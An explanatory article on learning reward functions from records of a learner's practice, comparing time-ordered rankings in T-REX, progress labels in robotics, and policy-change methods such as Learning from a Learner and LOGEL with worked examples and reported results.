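# When later attempts are not better: learning rewards from records of practice

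## Learning a reward from a sequence of attempts

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring what a person or machine is trying to achieve from a record of its behaviour. Most methods use the behaviour of an expert. A smaller group uses the behaviour of someone who is still learning, and assumes that people get better with practice. If later attempts are better than earlier ones, whatever they have more of is probably something the learner wants.

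Suppose an observer watches a person's first twenty tries at an unfamiliar video game. The player steers a boat around a harbour full of yellow buoys, red buoys and rocks. The observer can't see the score and doesn't know the rules. In the early tries, the boat runs onto rocks and bumps into buoys of both colours. By the last few, it touches most of the yellow buoys and avoids the red ones. It also stays closer to the left bank as the tries go on. The observer might guess that yellow buoys earn points and red ones lose them. The reason for staying near the left bank is less clear. It may earn points too, it may be a safe route to the buoys, or it may just be a habit. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, imagine a similar situation, in which a Frenchman watches a Japanese friend learn a board game and shares no language with her or her teacher.

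The vocabulary for such problems comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn by trial and error. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as the boat's position and the buoys still afloat. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The player's policy is her current way of playing, which changes as she learns. A *reward* is a function that scores states or behaviour by how well they serve her aim. An *attempt* is one complete try at the task, and researchers call it a *demonstration* once they use it as input to a method. The *return* of an attempt is the sum of its rewards. If a yellow buoy is worth 1 and a red one −1, an attempt in which she touches four yellow buoys and one red has a return of 3.

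Ordinary reinforcement learning begins with a reward and searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, and a method that does this is a *reward learner*. Recovering the reward can be more useful than copying the behaviour because a machine can optimise the reward in situations nobody demonstrated. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application, in which Google Maps learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and its recommendations improved by 16–24% on a measure of route quality.

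### Why a poor demonstrator is a problem

Ng and Russell introduced the task in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as extracting a reward from "observed, optimal behavior". The assumption of optimality is important because behaviour alone fits far too many rewards. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any record. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give another example in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. If a learner picks the same action every time, its reward function could reward only that action or reward all actions equally.

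*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer generally cannot infer both a person's reward and how she acts on it, including her mistakes, from her behaviour alone. A method must either assume something about how people act or learn it from other data. The usual assumption is that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

That assumption is wrong for a beginner. Rawat and Rust explain that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method, adjusts the reward until the policy it implies collects, on average, the same amount of each feature as the demonstrator did. If the boat player averages three yellow buoys and two rocks per try, so does the fitted policy. Occasional slips do little harm, but a mistake she makes in most of her attempts is indistinguishable from a preference. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse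 Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, point out that fitting by maximum likelihood tends to give high reward to whatever the demonstrator does often, whether or not it was a good idea. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a film service whose user explores several genres before finding out that thrillers are the favourite. If the service treats the early choices as near-optimal, it will mistake that exploration for the user's taste.

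This is why *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) describes the performance of such methods as tied to that of the demonstrator. As an exception, it notes Syed and Schapire's 2008 proof that an observer who already knows which features count for and against the true reward can find a policy guaranteed to beat the demonstrator. But the observer in the harbour game is still trying to learn which features count for the reward and which count against it.

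### What a ranking adds

Brown and colleagues instead learn a reward that explains why some attempts are better than others, without trying to justify any of them. Suppose the observer knows that only the numbers of yellow and red buoys matter, and that an attempt with four yellow buoys and one red was better than an attempt with one yellow and three red. Then three yellow buoys must be worth more than two red ones. This excludes the all-zero reward, which would make the two attempts equal. If another pair has the same number of yellow buoys and the better attempt has fewer red ones, red must be negative.

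The resulting reward can also be applied to play outside the range the observer saw. If each yellow buoy adds to the return, an attempt that collects all of them scores higher than any attempt in the record, and a machine can aim for it. Even the very poor early attempts help, since they show what to avoid.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) gives a sufficient condition for outperforming the demonstrator, but Kim and colleagues stress that this is not the same as recovering the true reward. They construct data sets in which some mixture of the demonstrators is arbitrarily close to optimal, yet a ranking-based method still returns a reward that is wrong by a fixed amount. So a machine might use a ranking to play the harbour game well without having learned the game's true reward.

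To get from a ranking to numbers, a reward learner needs a rule that links returns to preferences. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write J(A) and J(B) for the returns of two attempts. The probability that B ranks above A is

P(B above A) = exp(J(B)) / [exp(J(A)) + exp(J(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(J(B) − J(A)))]

If A's return is 2 and B's is 3, the difference is 1 and the probability is about 73%. If B's return were 5, the difference would be 3 and the probability about 95%. Equal returns give a probability of 50%.

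The reward learner starts from the rankings and uses the formula to look for the reward that makes them most probable. It does this by minimising the sum of −log P over all ranked pairs. A pair that the reward puts in the right order by one point adds 0.31 to the sum, and one in the wrong order by one point adds 1.31, so the fit moves towards rewards that reproduce the ranking. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences, and warns against reading the fitted scores as absolute measurements. Adding 100 to every return, for example, would not change any of the probabilities.

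*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference in reward matters, and the pairs are independent of one another. Pairs from a record of practice are far from independent because they share attempts. Twenty attempts make 190 pairs, and a single unlucky attempt affects 19 of them.

### What "later is better" saves

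People usually supply the ranking. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked non-experts to compare pairs of short clips, and used the comparisons to train simulated agents in novel behaviours with about an hour of human time. The work grows quickly with the number of attempts, because n attempts make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 66 pairs for twelve attempts and 190 for twenty.

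The judges also make mistakes. Brown and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of videos of Atari games and collected six judgements per pair. The majority judgement matched the true scores in 88.1% of pairs for Breakout, but in only 58.6% for the racing game Enduro. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) still lists the need for expert rankings as a weakness of T-REX, the method Brown and colleagues introduced. One alternative is to generate a ranking by adding more and more noise to a machine's imitation of the demonstrator, on the assumption that more noise means worse play. *Imitating the Imperfect* says this may fail in more complex domains.

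If a player's later attempts are better than her earlier ones, the order in which she made them is already a ranking, and nobody has to score or compare them. This *time-ordered ranking* places every later attempt above every earlier one without looking at the results. It can be worth using even with some errors, since the alternative may be judges who are right 60% or 80% of the time. A careless judge's errors are scattered, but a player who spends six tries on a bad idea puts a whole block of pairs in the wrong order, and every one of those errors favours the bad idea.

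### Three claims that sound alike

"Later is better" can mean at least three things.

- **Rising average:** average skill goes up over the whole record.
- **Step by step:** each attempt beats the one before.
- **Full order:** any later attempt beats any earlier one.

If every attempt beats the one before, then every attempt also beats all earlier ones, and the average score rises. Real records have exceptions, so some of these claims can hold while others fail. The table gives three invented records of twenty scores each. *Order accuracy*, in the last column, is the share of pairs, excluding ties, in which the later attempt is better.

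| Scores, in order of time | Average, first ten → last ten | Steps upward | Order accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 4, 3, … 20, 19 | 5.5 → 15.5 | 9 of 19 (47%) | 180 of 190 (95%) |
| 11, 12, … 20, then 1, 2, … 10 | 15.5 → 5.5 | 18 of 19 (95%) | 90 of 190 (47%) |
| 15, 14, … 1, then 30, 31, … 34 | 10.5 → 17.5 | 5 of 19 (26%) | 85 of 190 (45%) |

Ranking attempts by time is nearly right for the player with the zigzag scores, even though she gets worse on more than half of her steps. For the player who collapses halfway, the same method puts slightly fewer than half of the pairs in the right order, even though he improves on 18 of his 19 steps. The bottom row is the most worrying because the average score rises by two thirds and anyone would say this player had learned the game, yet most of the pairs are in the wrong order.

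Methods differ in what they assume about improvement across attempts. Ranking attempts by time assumes that every attempt is better than all the earlier ones, or nearly so. Methods that infer the reward from changes in a learner's policy need something closer to improvement at each step. For instance, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) looks for the reward that explains each update from one policy to the next. A person with a record of practice usually knows only that average performance went up, which is not enough for either kind of method.

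### Performance and skill

*Performance* is the result of one attempt. *Skill* is the lasting ability behind it, and one result measures it imperfectly because luck, tiredness and attention also affect the score. Suppose the boat player's skill rises by exactly one point per attempt, while her results are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of five points. Each attempt then has only about a 56% chance of beating the one before, though the twentieth has a better than 99% chance of beating the first.

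Performance and skill can differ for reasons other than noise. A player who tries a new way of steering may score worse for a while even though she is learning a great deal. She still has her old skill and could return to it. Performance can also rise without any gain in skill if the harbour has fewer rocks that day.

Jacq and colleagues count a new policy as an improvement on an old one if its return is higher on average. Averaging removes the effect of luck, but this definition would still count the new way of steering as a step backwards while the scores were down. When a reward learner applies the Bradley–Terry model to whole attempts, it compares what happened in one attempt with what happened in another. Order accuracy therefore depends on performance, and good evidence that someone's skill grew doesn't establish that the order is accurate.

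### Questions for someone with a record of practice

Learning a reward from such a record raises the following questions, and it makes sense to answer them in this order.

1. What does a method that ranks attempts by date assume, and how well has it worked?
2. What do methods that use changes in behaviour assume instead?
3. If some pairs are in the wrong order, do the errors only make the differences in reward too small (*shrinkage*), or do they give some feature the opposite sign to the true one (*reversal*)?
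4. How often is a later attempt really better in tasks of this kind?
5. Is there a *plateau* in the record, a stretch in which average performance doesn't improve?
6. Is there a *dip*, a temporary fall in performance, perhaps because the learner was trying a new method?
7. Could the record cover only part of a *U-shaped development*, in which good performance gives way to a long period of worse performance before it returns?
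8. Did the learner make all the attempts under the same conditions?
9. Which pairs are worth comparing, and would an explicit model of the learner do better than a ranking?
10. How can one check, before a machine acts on the reward, that it doesn't favour something the learner was trying to avoid?

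## Ranking demonstrations by date

Brown and colleagues ran the most direct test of ranking attempts by date. Their method, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), works with any ranking. They usually ranked attempts by their true scores, but they also tried ranking them in the order a learner had produced them.

### How T-REX works

T-REX starts from a list of attempts ranked from worst to best. It needs only what an observer could see, such as video frames or the positions of a robot's joints, and not the actions the demonstrator chose.

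1. Pick two attempts at random and cut a short clip from each. Label the clip from the higher-ranked attempt as the better one.
2. Use a neural network to assign a reward to every state in both clips, and add up the rewards in each clip.
3. Adjust the network so that the clip with the better label tends to get the higher total. Repeat with thousands of pairs.
4. Train a new agent by reinforcement learning, with the network's output as its reward.

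The third step fits the Bradley–Terry model as before, with clip totals in place of returns.

Clips are useful because a neural network needs many examples and ranked attempts are scarce. Nine attempts make only 36 pairs, but Brown and colleagues used 5,000 pairs of 50-step clips in their robot experiments, cut from attempts 1,000 steps long. Using clips also makes the labels noisier. A good attempt has bad moments, so a clip of the boat hitting a rock on the player's best try is labeled better than a clip of a clean pass on her worst. These errors should mostly average out over thousands of clips. An error in the ranking itself won't, because each of the 36 pairs supplies about 140 clip pairs, and all of them get the wrong label if the two attempts are ranked in the wrong order.

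For the robots, Brown and colleagues trained an ensemble of five networks, each on its own random clips. They put the outputs on the same scale and used the average as the reward, together with a standard penalty for straining the joints. The penalty alone did not get a robot to move forward, so forward movement depended on the learned reward. For Atari games, they hid the score and the number of lives, since a network could otherwise have learned to read the score off the screen.

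### Replacing the true ranking with time order

The time-order experiment used three simulated robots: the two-legged HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper, and the four-legged Ant. Each had to move forward as fast as possible without falling over. To produce the demonstrations, Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the true reward with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They saved its policy every five steps over 500 steps of training and recorded one attempt from each saved version.

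They made several data sets, called stages, from these attempts. For example, stage 1 for HalfCheetah contains only the nine worst attempts, and stage 3 contains the 24 worst. They ran T-REX on each stage with the true ranking, and then with the same attempts ranked by time. The table gives the average distance the resulting agents travelled.

| Robot and stage | Attempts | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, time order |
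|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 9 | 12.52 | 46.90 | 51.39 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 12 | 44.98 | 61.56 | 54.90 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 24 | 89.87 | 143.40 | 154.67 |
| Hopper 1 | 9 | 3.70 | 15.13 | 10.66 |
| Hopper 2 | 12 | 5.40 | 10.10 | 11.41 |
| Hopper 3 | 18 | 7.95 | 15.80 | 11.17 |
| Ant 1 | 12 | 1.56 | 4.93 | 5.55 |
| Ant 2 | 40 | 54.64 | 7.34 | 1.28 |

The new agent given the time order beat the best demonstration in seven of eight cases, as did the agent given the true ranking. Time order did better than the true ranking in four cases, but it would be wrong to call that an advantage of dates.

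The gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. In HalfCheetah stage 3, the standard deviation over 25 trials was 57.43 with time order and 3.84 with the true ranking. In Hopper stages 1 and 3, time order reduced the distance by about 30%.

The Ant results are weak evidence in either direction. In stage 2, the method failed even with the true ranking, so the even lower figure for time order can't be attributed to the dates. In stage 1, both versions beat the best demonstration, but that demonstration had barely moved. An agent with the true reward travels 182.23 in Ant, compared with 199.11 in HalfCheetah and 15.94 in Hopper.

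Brown and colleagues do not report the order accuracy of their time-ordered rankings. This is the biggest gap in the experiment for anyone with a record of practice, because we can't tell whether T-REX coped with many wrongly ordered pairs or had very few. They also used true returns to select the worst attempts, which someone without scores couldn't do. That selection may have made the test harder, since attempts of similar quality are easy to put in the wrong order.

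The HalfCheetah results also show how an early record can limit what a reward learner learns. The robot crawled before it tried to walk upright. When Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the stage 1 attempts with the true ranking, it also crawled, but faster. The reward captured the aim of moving forward, but apparently also some of the beginner's way of moving.

### How many wrong pairs T-REX tolerates

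Brown and colleagues tested the effect of ranking errors on Hopper stage 1. They began with the correct ranking of nine attempts, swapped neighbouring attempts at random, and repeated the experiment nine times at each level of error. T-REX still performed reasonably well with up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order, or roughly five of the 36.

The 15% figure is not a general safety limit. Swapping neighbours mostly confuses attempts of nearly equal quality. Suppose instead that a learner improves steadily except for her sixth attempt, which is the worst of the nine. Ranking by date again gets five pairs wrong, but all five favour whatever she did in that bad attempt. The error rate is the same, but the damage to the reward could be much greater, as a later section works out.

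The second test used the crowd workers' judgements of Atari videos. There were 12 attempts per game, again from PPO agents. The table shows the scores T-REX reached using the crowd's rankings and those it reached using the true rankings.

| Game | Crowd accuracy | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, crowd ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 88.1% | 32 | 221.3 | 253.2 |
| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 600 | 1,032.5 | 1,005.3 |
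| Seaquest | 80.4% | 600 | 747.3 | 655.3 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −6 | −2.0 | −13.0 |
| Hero | 77.6% | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Q*bert | 75.9% | 800 | 32,345.8 | 66,082 |
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 3,457.2 |
| Enduro | 58.6% | 84 | 586.8 | 0.03 |

Ranking accuracy alone does not predict whether the reward will be usable. Performance collapsed in Enduro at 58.6% accuracy and got much worse in Pong at 79.6%, while Beam Rider did as well at 63.0% as with a perfect ranking. It also matters which pairs are wrong and how easy the game's reward is to learn. Hero, for example, failed with both the date ranking and the perfect one.

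The crowd's votes also had an advantage over dates because they could be used to remove close pairs. Brown and colleagues dropped a pair if the workers' votes tied or if most workers were unsure, which left between 54 and 59 of the 66 pairs. Dates don't show which pairs are close, so a ranking by date keeps all of them.

Even a perfect ranking can produce a bad reward. In Pong, the reward that T-REX learned from true rankings favoured long, close games. In Q\*bert, the learned reward predicted scores poorly outside the range of the demonstrations, yet the agent scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. It had learned to lure an enemy off the edge repeatedly, a trick that appears in none of the demonstrations.

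### Why a PPO agent is a favourable case

PPO agents tend to improve more smoothly than people. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which describes a forerunner of PPO, proves that expected return never falls under an idealised version of its algorithm. PPO has no such guarantee, but it discourages sudden changes to the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that once an update has changed an action's probability by more than a set proportion, changing it further in that direction does not improve the objective.

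A person is under no similar restraint, so the boat player can give up her way of steering after ten tries and start again with another. She can also get tired or bored, and she may have to work out what scores points, whereas the PPO agent received the true reward throughout training.

Even PPO did not always improve steadily, but because Brown and colleagues knew the scores, they could adjust which attempts they used. In Enduro, the agent scored zero until after 3,000 training updates, so they took their first attempt from update 3,100 and then one from every 50th update. If they had started from the beginning at the same spacing, about the first 60 attempts would have scored zero, and ranking by date would have treated each as better than the last. In Seaquest, the agent learned so fast that they took an attempt from every fifth update.

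Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on human play, using novices' games from *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset* (2017). It beat the best human attempt in three of five games: Q\*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It did worse than the best human in Ms Pacman and scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge. But Brown and colleagues ranked the attempts by score, after removing any with equal scores, and did not require the 12 attempts for a game to come from one player. So the experiment shows that T-REX can learn from human play in some games if the ranking is right, but not whether the order in which a person practises would be a good enough ranking.

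Later users of T-REX have other sources of rankings. *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery* (2024) applies the method to a surgical robot and lists practical ways to obtain attempts and preferences. The list includes asking a person to compare attempts that the robot generated and adding noise to an imitation of the demonstrator, but it does not include using the dates of attempts.

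Based on the T-REX results, dates can probably replace scores for human practice if the order is mostly right and the mistakes are between attempts of similar quality. Whether people's records meet those conditions depends on how people learn, which can't be determined from experiments with a PPO agent.

### Later moments within one attempt

T-REX also relied on timing within each attempt. In most of the Atari experiments, the clip from the better attempt never started earlier in its game than the clip from the worse one. Brown and colleagues found that this restriction worked better than choosing clips freely, probably in part because it encourages a reward that rises as the game goes on. The restriction assumes that later moments in an attempt tend to show more progress, which is different from assuming that later attempts are better.

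Robot researchers use the within-attempt assumption widely. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, describe it as the most common way to label progress without human annotation. The usual label for frame t of a successful attempt with T frames is

progress = t / T

If a video of a robot putting a cup on a shelf has 100 frames, frame 25 is labeled 0.25 and frame 80 is labeled 0.80, whatever they show. A model trained on many such videos can estimate progress in a new one, and a robot can use increases in that estimate as a reward.

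The idea has several versions. *Rank2Reward* (2024) uses only the order of frames, and explicitly assumes that demonstrations are optimal and make steady progress towards the goal. *π∗0.6* (2025), which describes a robot control model that learns from experience, trains a value function to predict how many steps remain until success and gives failed attempts a very low value. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses t/T for expert demonstrations but not for failures, where progress may go up and down. To learn from failures, it compares whole attempts by outcome or progress, without regard to date. The two videos being compared have the same number of frames so that length can't be mistaken for quality.

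The weakness of t/T is that it keeps rising even when the work goes backwards. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *UR-VC*, give the example of a robot that smooths a garment and then loses its grip, which puts the wrinkles back. Over any stretch of H frames the label rises by H/T, so in the cup example every ten frames add 0.1, including the ten in which the robot drops the cup. The labels are also inconsistent between attempts: the same half-folded shirt might be labelled 0.4 if the operator worked quickly and 0.6 if the operator paused beforehand.

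To correct this, they find similar-looking frames in other attempts and average those frames' time labels. By this measure, for 13.4% of frames in 150 attempts at folding cloth, progress fell over the next 1.7 seconds or so. Nobody measured true progress, so the accuracy of that figure depends on how well the averaging corrects the labels.

Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Event2Reward*, since people reviewed the recordings. Of the 25,592 successful robot attempts in their collection, 7,663 (30%) contained a stall or a loss of progress from which the robot later recovered. The share was about 14% in one large source and 41% in another. These counts suggest that success alone doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds, although Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) write in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that it does hold on successful demonstrations.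 A careful expert's demonstrations may well be smoother than the robot attempts in *Event2Reward*.

Evidence about practice can't settle whether t/T is a good label. Studies of practice usually compare the results of whole attempts, and you can't tell from a final score when the good and bad moments occurred. The boat player could improve with each of her twenty tries and still spend the last minute of each one drifting back towards the rocks. A robot could make steady progress within each attempt and be no better on the hundredth than on the first.

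The success of t/T labels in robotics is equally poor evidence for ranking attempts by date. The last frame of a successful attempt shows the finished task, so the label is right at the end even if it is wrong in the middle. In a record of practice, the final attempt may be one of the worst, so ranking by date can be wrong even at the end.

An experiment by Nie and colleagues illustrates how separate the two kinds of information are. They trained simulated robots on four tasks, using rewards from models trained with different kinds of supervision, and measured average success during training. With time labels alone, average success was 19.6%. Adding comparisons between whole attempts left it at 19.4%. Adding comparisons between moments within an attempt, such as before and after a robot dropped something, raised it to 36.7%.

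## Inferring a reward from changes in behaviour

If the boat player steers towards yellow buoys more often than she did a few tries ago, she probably likes yellow buoys, even if nobody knows which of her tries went better. Some methods learn a reward from such changes instead of ranking attempts as T-REX does. They estimate the learner's policy at several points in the record and look for a reward that would have led her from each policy to the next. This requires an assumption about how learners change, and the inferred reward can be wrong if that assumption is wrong.

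### Soft policy improvement

Jacq and colleagues call their method Learning from a Learner. They assume that the learner works out how good each action is under her current policy and then shifts towards the better ones. A learner who always switched to the best action would never explore, so they also assume that she maximises her reward plus α times the *entropy* of her policy, which measures how evenly she spreads her choices.

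Under these assumptions, her new policy π₂ follows from her old policy π₁ by a rule called *soft policy improvement*:

π₂(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / α)

Here Q(s, a) is the total she can expect if she takes action a in state s and then follows her old policy. The symbol ∝ means that the probabilities are proportional to the right-hand side and add up to one. A small α puts nearly all the probability on the best action, and a large α spreads it out.

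An observer who knows both policies can run this rule backwards. The recovered reward is

r̄(s, a) = α ln π₂(a|s) + αγ E[KL(π₁(·|s′) ‖ π₂(·|s′))]

The first term comes from taking the logarithm of the rule. The more often the new policy chooses an action, the more valuable that action must be. This value includes everything that happens afterwards, but a reward should cover only the present step, so the second term removes the value of later steps. Here s′ is the next state, E is an average over the possible next states, and γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies differ in the next state. If the learner used to choose evenly between two actions there and now chooses them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.51. With α = 0.7 and γ = 0.96, the second term adds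 0.34 to the reward for the action that led there.

The recovered reward can differ from the true one by a *shaping* term, f(s) − γE[f(s′)], which adds points in one state and takes them back in the next. Jacq and colleagues prove that shaping doesn't change the optimal policy. If the true reward depends only on the state and the environment has no randomness, the observer can remove the shaping and recover the reward up to a constant.

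### When the learner tries something worse

Suppose each try at the harbour game is a single choice between a yellow buoy, worth 1, and a red buoy, worth −1. Nothing follows the choice, so the second term disappears. The player wants to find out what red buoys do and picks red 70% of the time. With α = 0.7, the method gives

r̄(red) − r̄(yellow) = 0.7 ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.59

The true difference is −2, so the inferred difference has the wrong sign. A different α would change the size of the error but not correct the sign.

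The old policy doesn't appear in this calculation. Even if the player had picked red 90% of the time before and was losing interest in it, the method would still rate red higher by 0.59. This is because soft policy improvement would take a learner to her final policy in one update when each try is a single choice. In longer tasks, the old policy affects the result through the second term.

The formula's output also doesn't show when something has gone wrong, because for any two policies that give every action a nonzero probability, it returns a reward under which the second is a perfect soft improvement on the first. A longer record allows a partial check, since the same reward must explain every change, apart from a separate shaping term for each. A brief experiment with red buoys might then produce a poor fit, but a long one might not.

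### How well Learning from a Learner works

Jacq and colleagues first tested the formula in a small grid world, where they knew both policies exactly. The learner began by moving at random and scored −19.7, and one soft improvement raised its score to 0.72. An agent trained on the reward they recovered from that single change scored 5.68, the best possible score.

They then gave the observer only 1,000 state–action pairs from each policy and had it assume α = 0.7 when the true value was 0.3. They tried four kinds of learner, only one of which used soft policy improvement.

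| How the learner changed | Changes observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Blends of random and optimal play | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer beat three of the learners, and its shortfall against Q-learning is well within the variation between runs. The wrong α may have done little harm because α multiplies both terms of the formula, so a wrong value only rescales the recovered reward. But these learners were all progressing towards a good policy, and Jacq and colleagues did not include one that spends a long time on a bad approach.

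For a harder test, they observed PPO agents learning to control simulated robots, using 2,048 state–action pairs from each policy. They scaled scores so that the first observed policy scored 0 and the last scored 1. Agents trained on the recovered rewards reached 1.54 on Reacher (a robot arm that has to touch a target), 1.53 on Ant and 1.40 on HalfCheetah.

On Hopper, the score was −0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.78. The new agent ended up about as far below the learner's first observed policy as the learner had climbed above it. The agent had started as a copy of the learner's last observed behaviour, so training on the recovered reward made it much worse.

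Jacq and colleagues offer a tentative explanation and leave testing it to future work. The Hopper robot often falls over early in training and can't get up. The observer may have mistaken these fallen states for rewarding ones. T-REX did learn a usable Hopper reward from time-ordered attempts, though from a different stretch of training.

The end of the record is especially important for Learning from a Learner. In larger tasks, the learned reward often failed to generalise to new states, so Jacq and colleagues start the search for a reward from an imitation of the last observed behaviour. That should help if the learner finished well, but if the record stops during a dip, the search starts from a reward that favours what she was doing then.

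### Following the gradient

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, by Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, argues against assuming that each policy is better than the last, because people make mistakes as they learn. Its method, LOGEL, instead assumes that each change in policy follows the *gradient*, the direction in which a small step would raise the expected return fastest.

LOGEL describes a policy by a set of numbers θ, called its parameters. One of them might be how sharply the boat player turns towards yellow buoys. The reward is a weighted sum of features the observer already knows about, such as the numbers of yellow and red buoys, and the task is to find the weights ω. If ψ(θ) is the average amount of each feature that a policy collects, one update is

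θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + ηₜ ∇ψₜ ω

The learning rate ηₜ sets the size of the step. The matrix ∇ψₜ records how much each feature would change if each parameter changed slightly. Writing Δₜ for the observed change θₜ₊₁ − θₜ, LOGEL picks the weights that minimise the squared difference between the changes the observer saw and the changes the rule predicts:

ω̂ = (Σₜ ηₜ² ∇ψₜᵀ∇ψₜ)⁻¹ (Σₜ ηₜ ∇ψₜᵀΔₜ)

With one parameter and one feature, the reward weight can be found by division. Suppose an extra unit of turning would gain the player two yellow buoys at the current slope, the learning rate is 0.1, and she increases her turning by 0.2. The estimated weight is 0.2 / (0.1 × 2) = 1, so a yellow buoy is worth one point.

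An observer usually knows neither the parameters nor the learning rates. LOGEL therefore fits a policy to each batch of behaviour by imitation and then alternates between estimating the learning rates and estimating the weights.

### Overshooting and moving backwards

LOGEL can recover the right reward even when performance falls, if the learner moved in the right direction but went too far. Suppose the player touches 10 − (θ − 1)² yellow buoys on average. At θ = 0 she touches nine, and the slope is 2. With a learning rate of 1.5 she moves to θ = 3, where she turns so sharply that she touches only six. Ranking the attempts by date would give evidence against yellow buoys, because the later attempt has fewer of them. LOGEL computes the reward per yellow buoy as 3 / (1.5 × 2) = 1, which is correct.

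The method has much more trouble with a learner who keeps moving in the wrong direction. With the slope again fixed at 2 and the learning rate known and fixed at 0.1, each forward step of 0.2 implies a weight of 1, and each backward step of 0.2 implies −1. The formula averages these weights. Three steps forward and one back shrink the estimate to 0.5, while two forward and three back reverse its sign, giving −0.2. A player who spends several tries moving away from yellow buoys to test another idea could easily cause such a reversal.

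LOGEL can estimate a separate learning rate for each step, but it can't explain a backward step this way. A backward step needs a negative rate, and LOGEL requires every rate to be at least a small positive number. When a step goes against the estimated gradient, LOGEL sets the rate to that minimum, so the rule predicts almost no movement and nearly the whole step remains as error. Allowing negative rates wouldn't solve the problem, because reversing the signs of all the rates and all the weights would fit the record equally well. The observer then couldn't tell whether the player wanted yellow buoys or wanted to avoid them.

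Estimating a separate learning rate for each step can even make an abrupt change more damaging. Suppose the player takes five forward steps of 0.2 and one backward step of 0.6, still with a slope of 2. With a fixed learning rate, the estimated weight is positive, because she moved forward overall. With separate rates, a positive weight fits the five forward steps but leaves a squared error of 0.6² = 0.36 from the backward step, while a negative weight fits the backward step and leaves an error of only 5 × 0.2² = 0.20. The negative weight therefore fits better, even though five of her six steps were forward. People who drop one technique and take up another might well make changes like this.

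### LOGEL against Learning from a Learner

Ramponi and colleagues compared the two methods in a grid world with four kinds of learner. LOGEL recovered the reward weights for all four, including learners that don't explicitly follow a gradient. Learning from a Learner failed with a policy-gradient learner and needed more observed steps than LOGEL for two of the other learners.

The robot results are mixed. On Hopper, LOGEL found a reward that worked, but Learning from a Learner failed again. On Reacher, agents learned more slowly from LOGEL's reward, and a reviewer for the NeurIPS conference noted that Learning from a Learner did significantly better there.

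The Hopper comparison is also less impressive than it looks, because LOGEL was given two features, the distance moved since the previous step and the size of the action, and had to find only their weights. Learning from a Learner had to fit a neural network without those features. One reviewer of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* wrote that this could easily explain the difference. Another asked how often a gradient learner with a sensible learning rate would suffer a large drop in performance. A third wanted a test on data from people, which the main experiments do not include.

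Anyone working from a human record would have trouble getting enough data. Ramponi and colleagues show that poor estimates of the gradient can bias the weights, and that observing more learning steps doesn't remove this bias. The observer needs more behaviour from each policy, but a person who adjusts her play after every try provides only one attempt per policy.

### Later work on gradient learners

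Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, address this shortage by combining neighbouring attempts. Their method, *bundle behaviour cloning*, fits one policy to each bundle of consecutive attempts, then searches for a reward that explains the changes between bundles. The reward can be a neural network, so the observer doesn't have to choose the features. The observer also doesn't need to know how the learner's policy works internally.

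They tested the method on a 7 × 7 grid with 5,000 attempts in bundles of 15. A policy trained on the recovered reward averaged 57.8, against 57.5 for a policy trained on the true one. The average fell to 46.9 when the network they used for imitation had twice as many hidden units as the learner's. The first 750 attempts were enough to recover the rough shape of the reward. Estimates varied most for squares the learner had rarely visited.

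A larger bundle gives more data but mixes policies that differ more. Bundling works if the learner changes slowly. If the boat player changes how she steers halfway through a bundle, the fitted policy is a blend of two techniques that she may never have combined. The method also assumes that the learner follows the gradient with a small, known learning rate, so it cannot handle a long run of backward steps.

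*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) describes a *passive* method, in which the observer cannot control what the learners try. One application is inferring the objective an adversary's radar is optimizing as it tunes itself.

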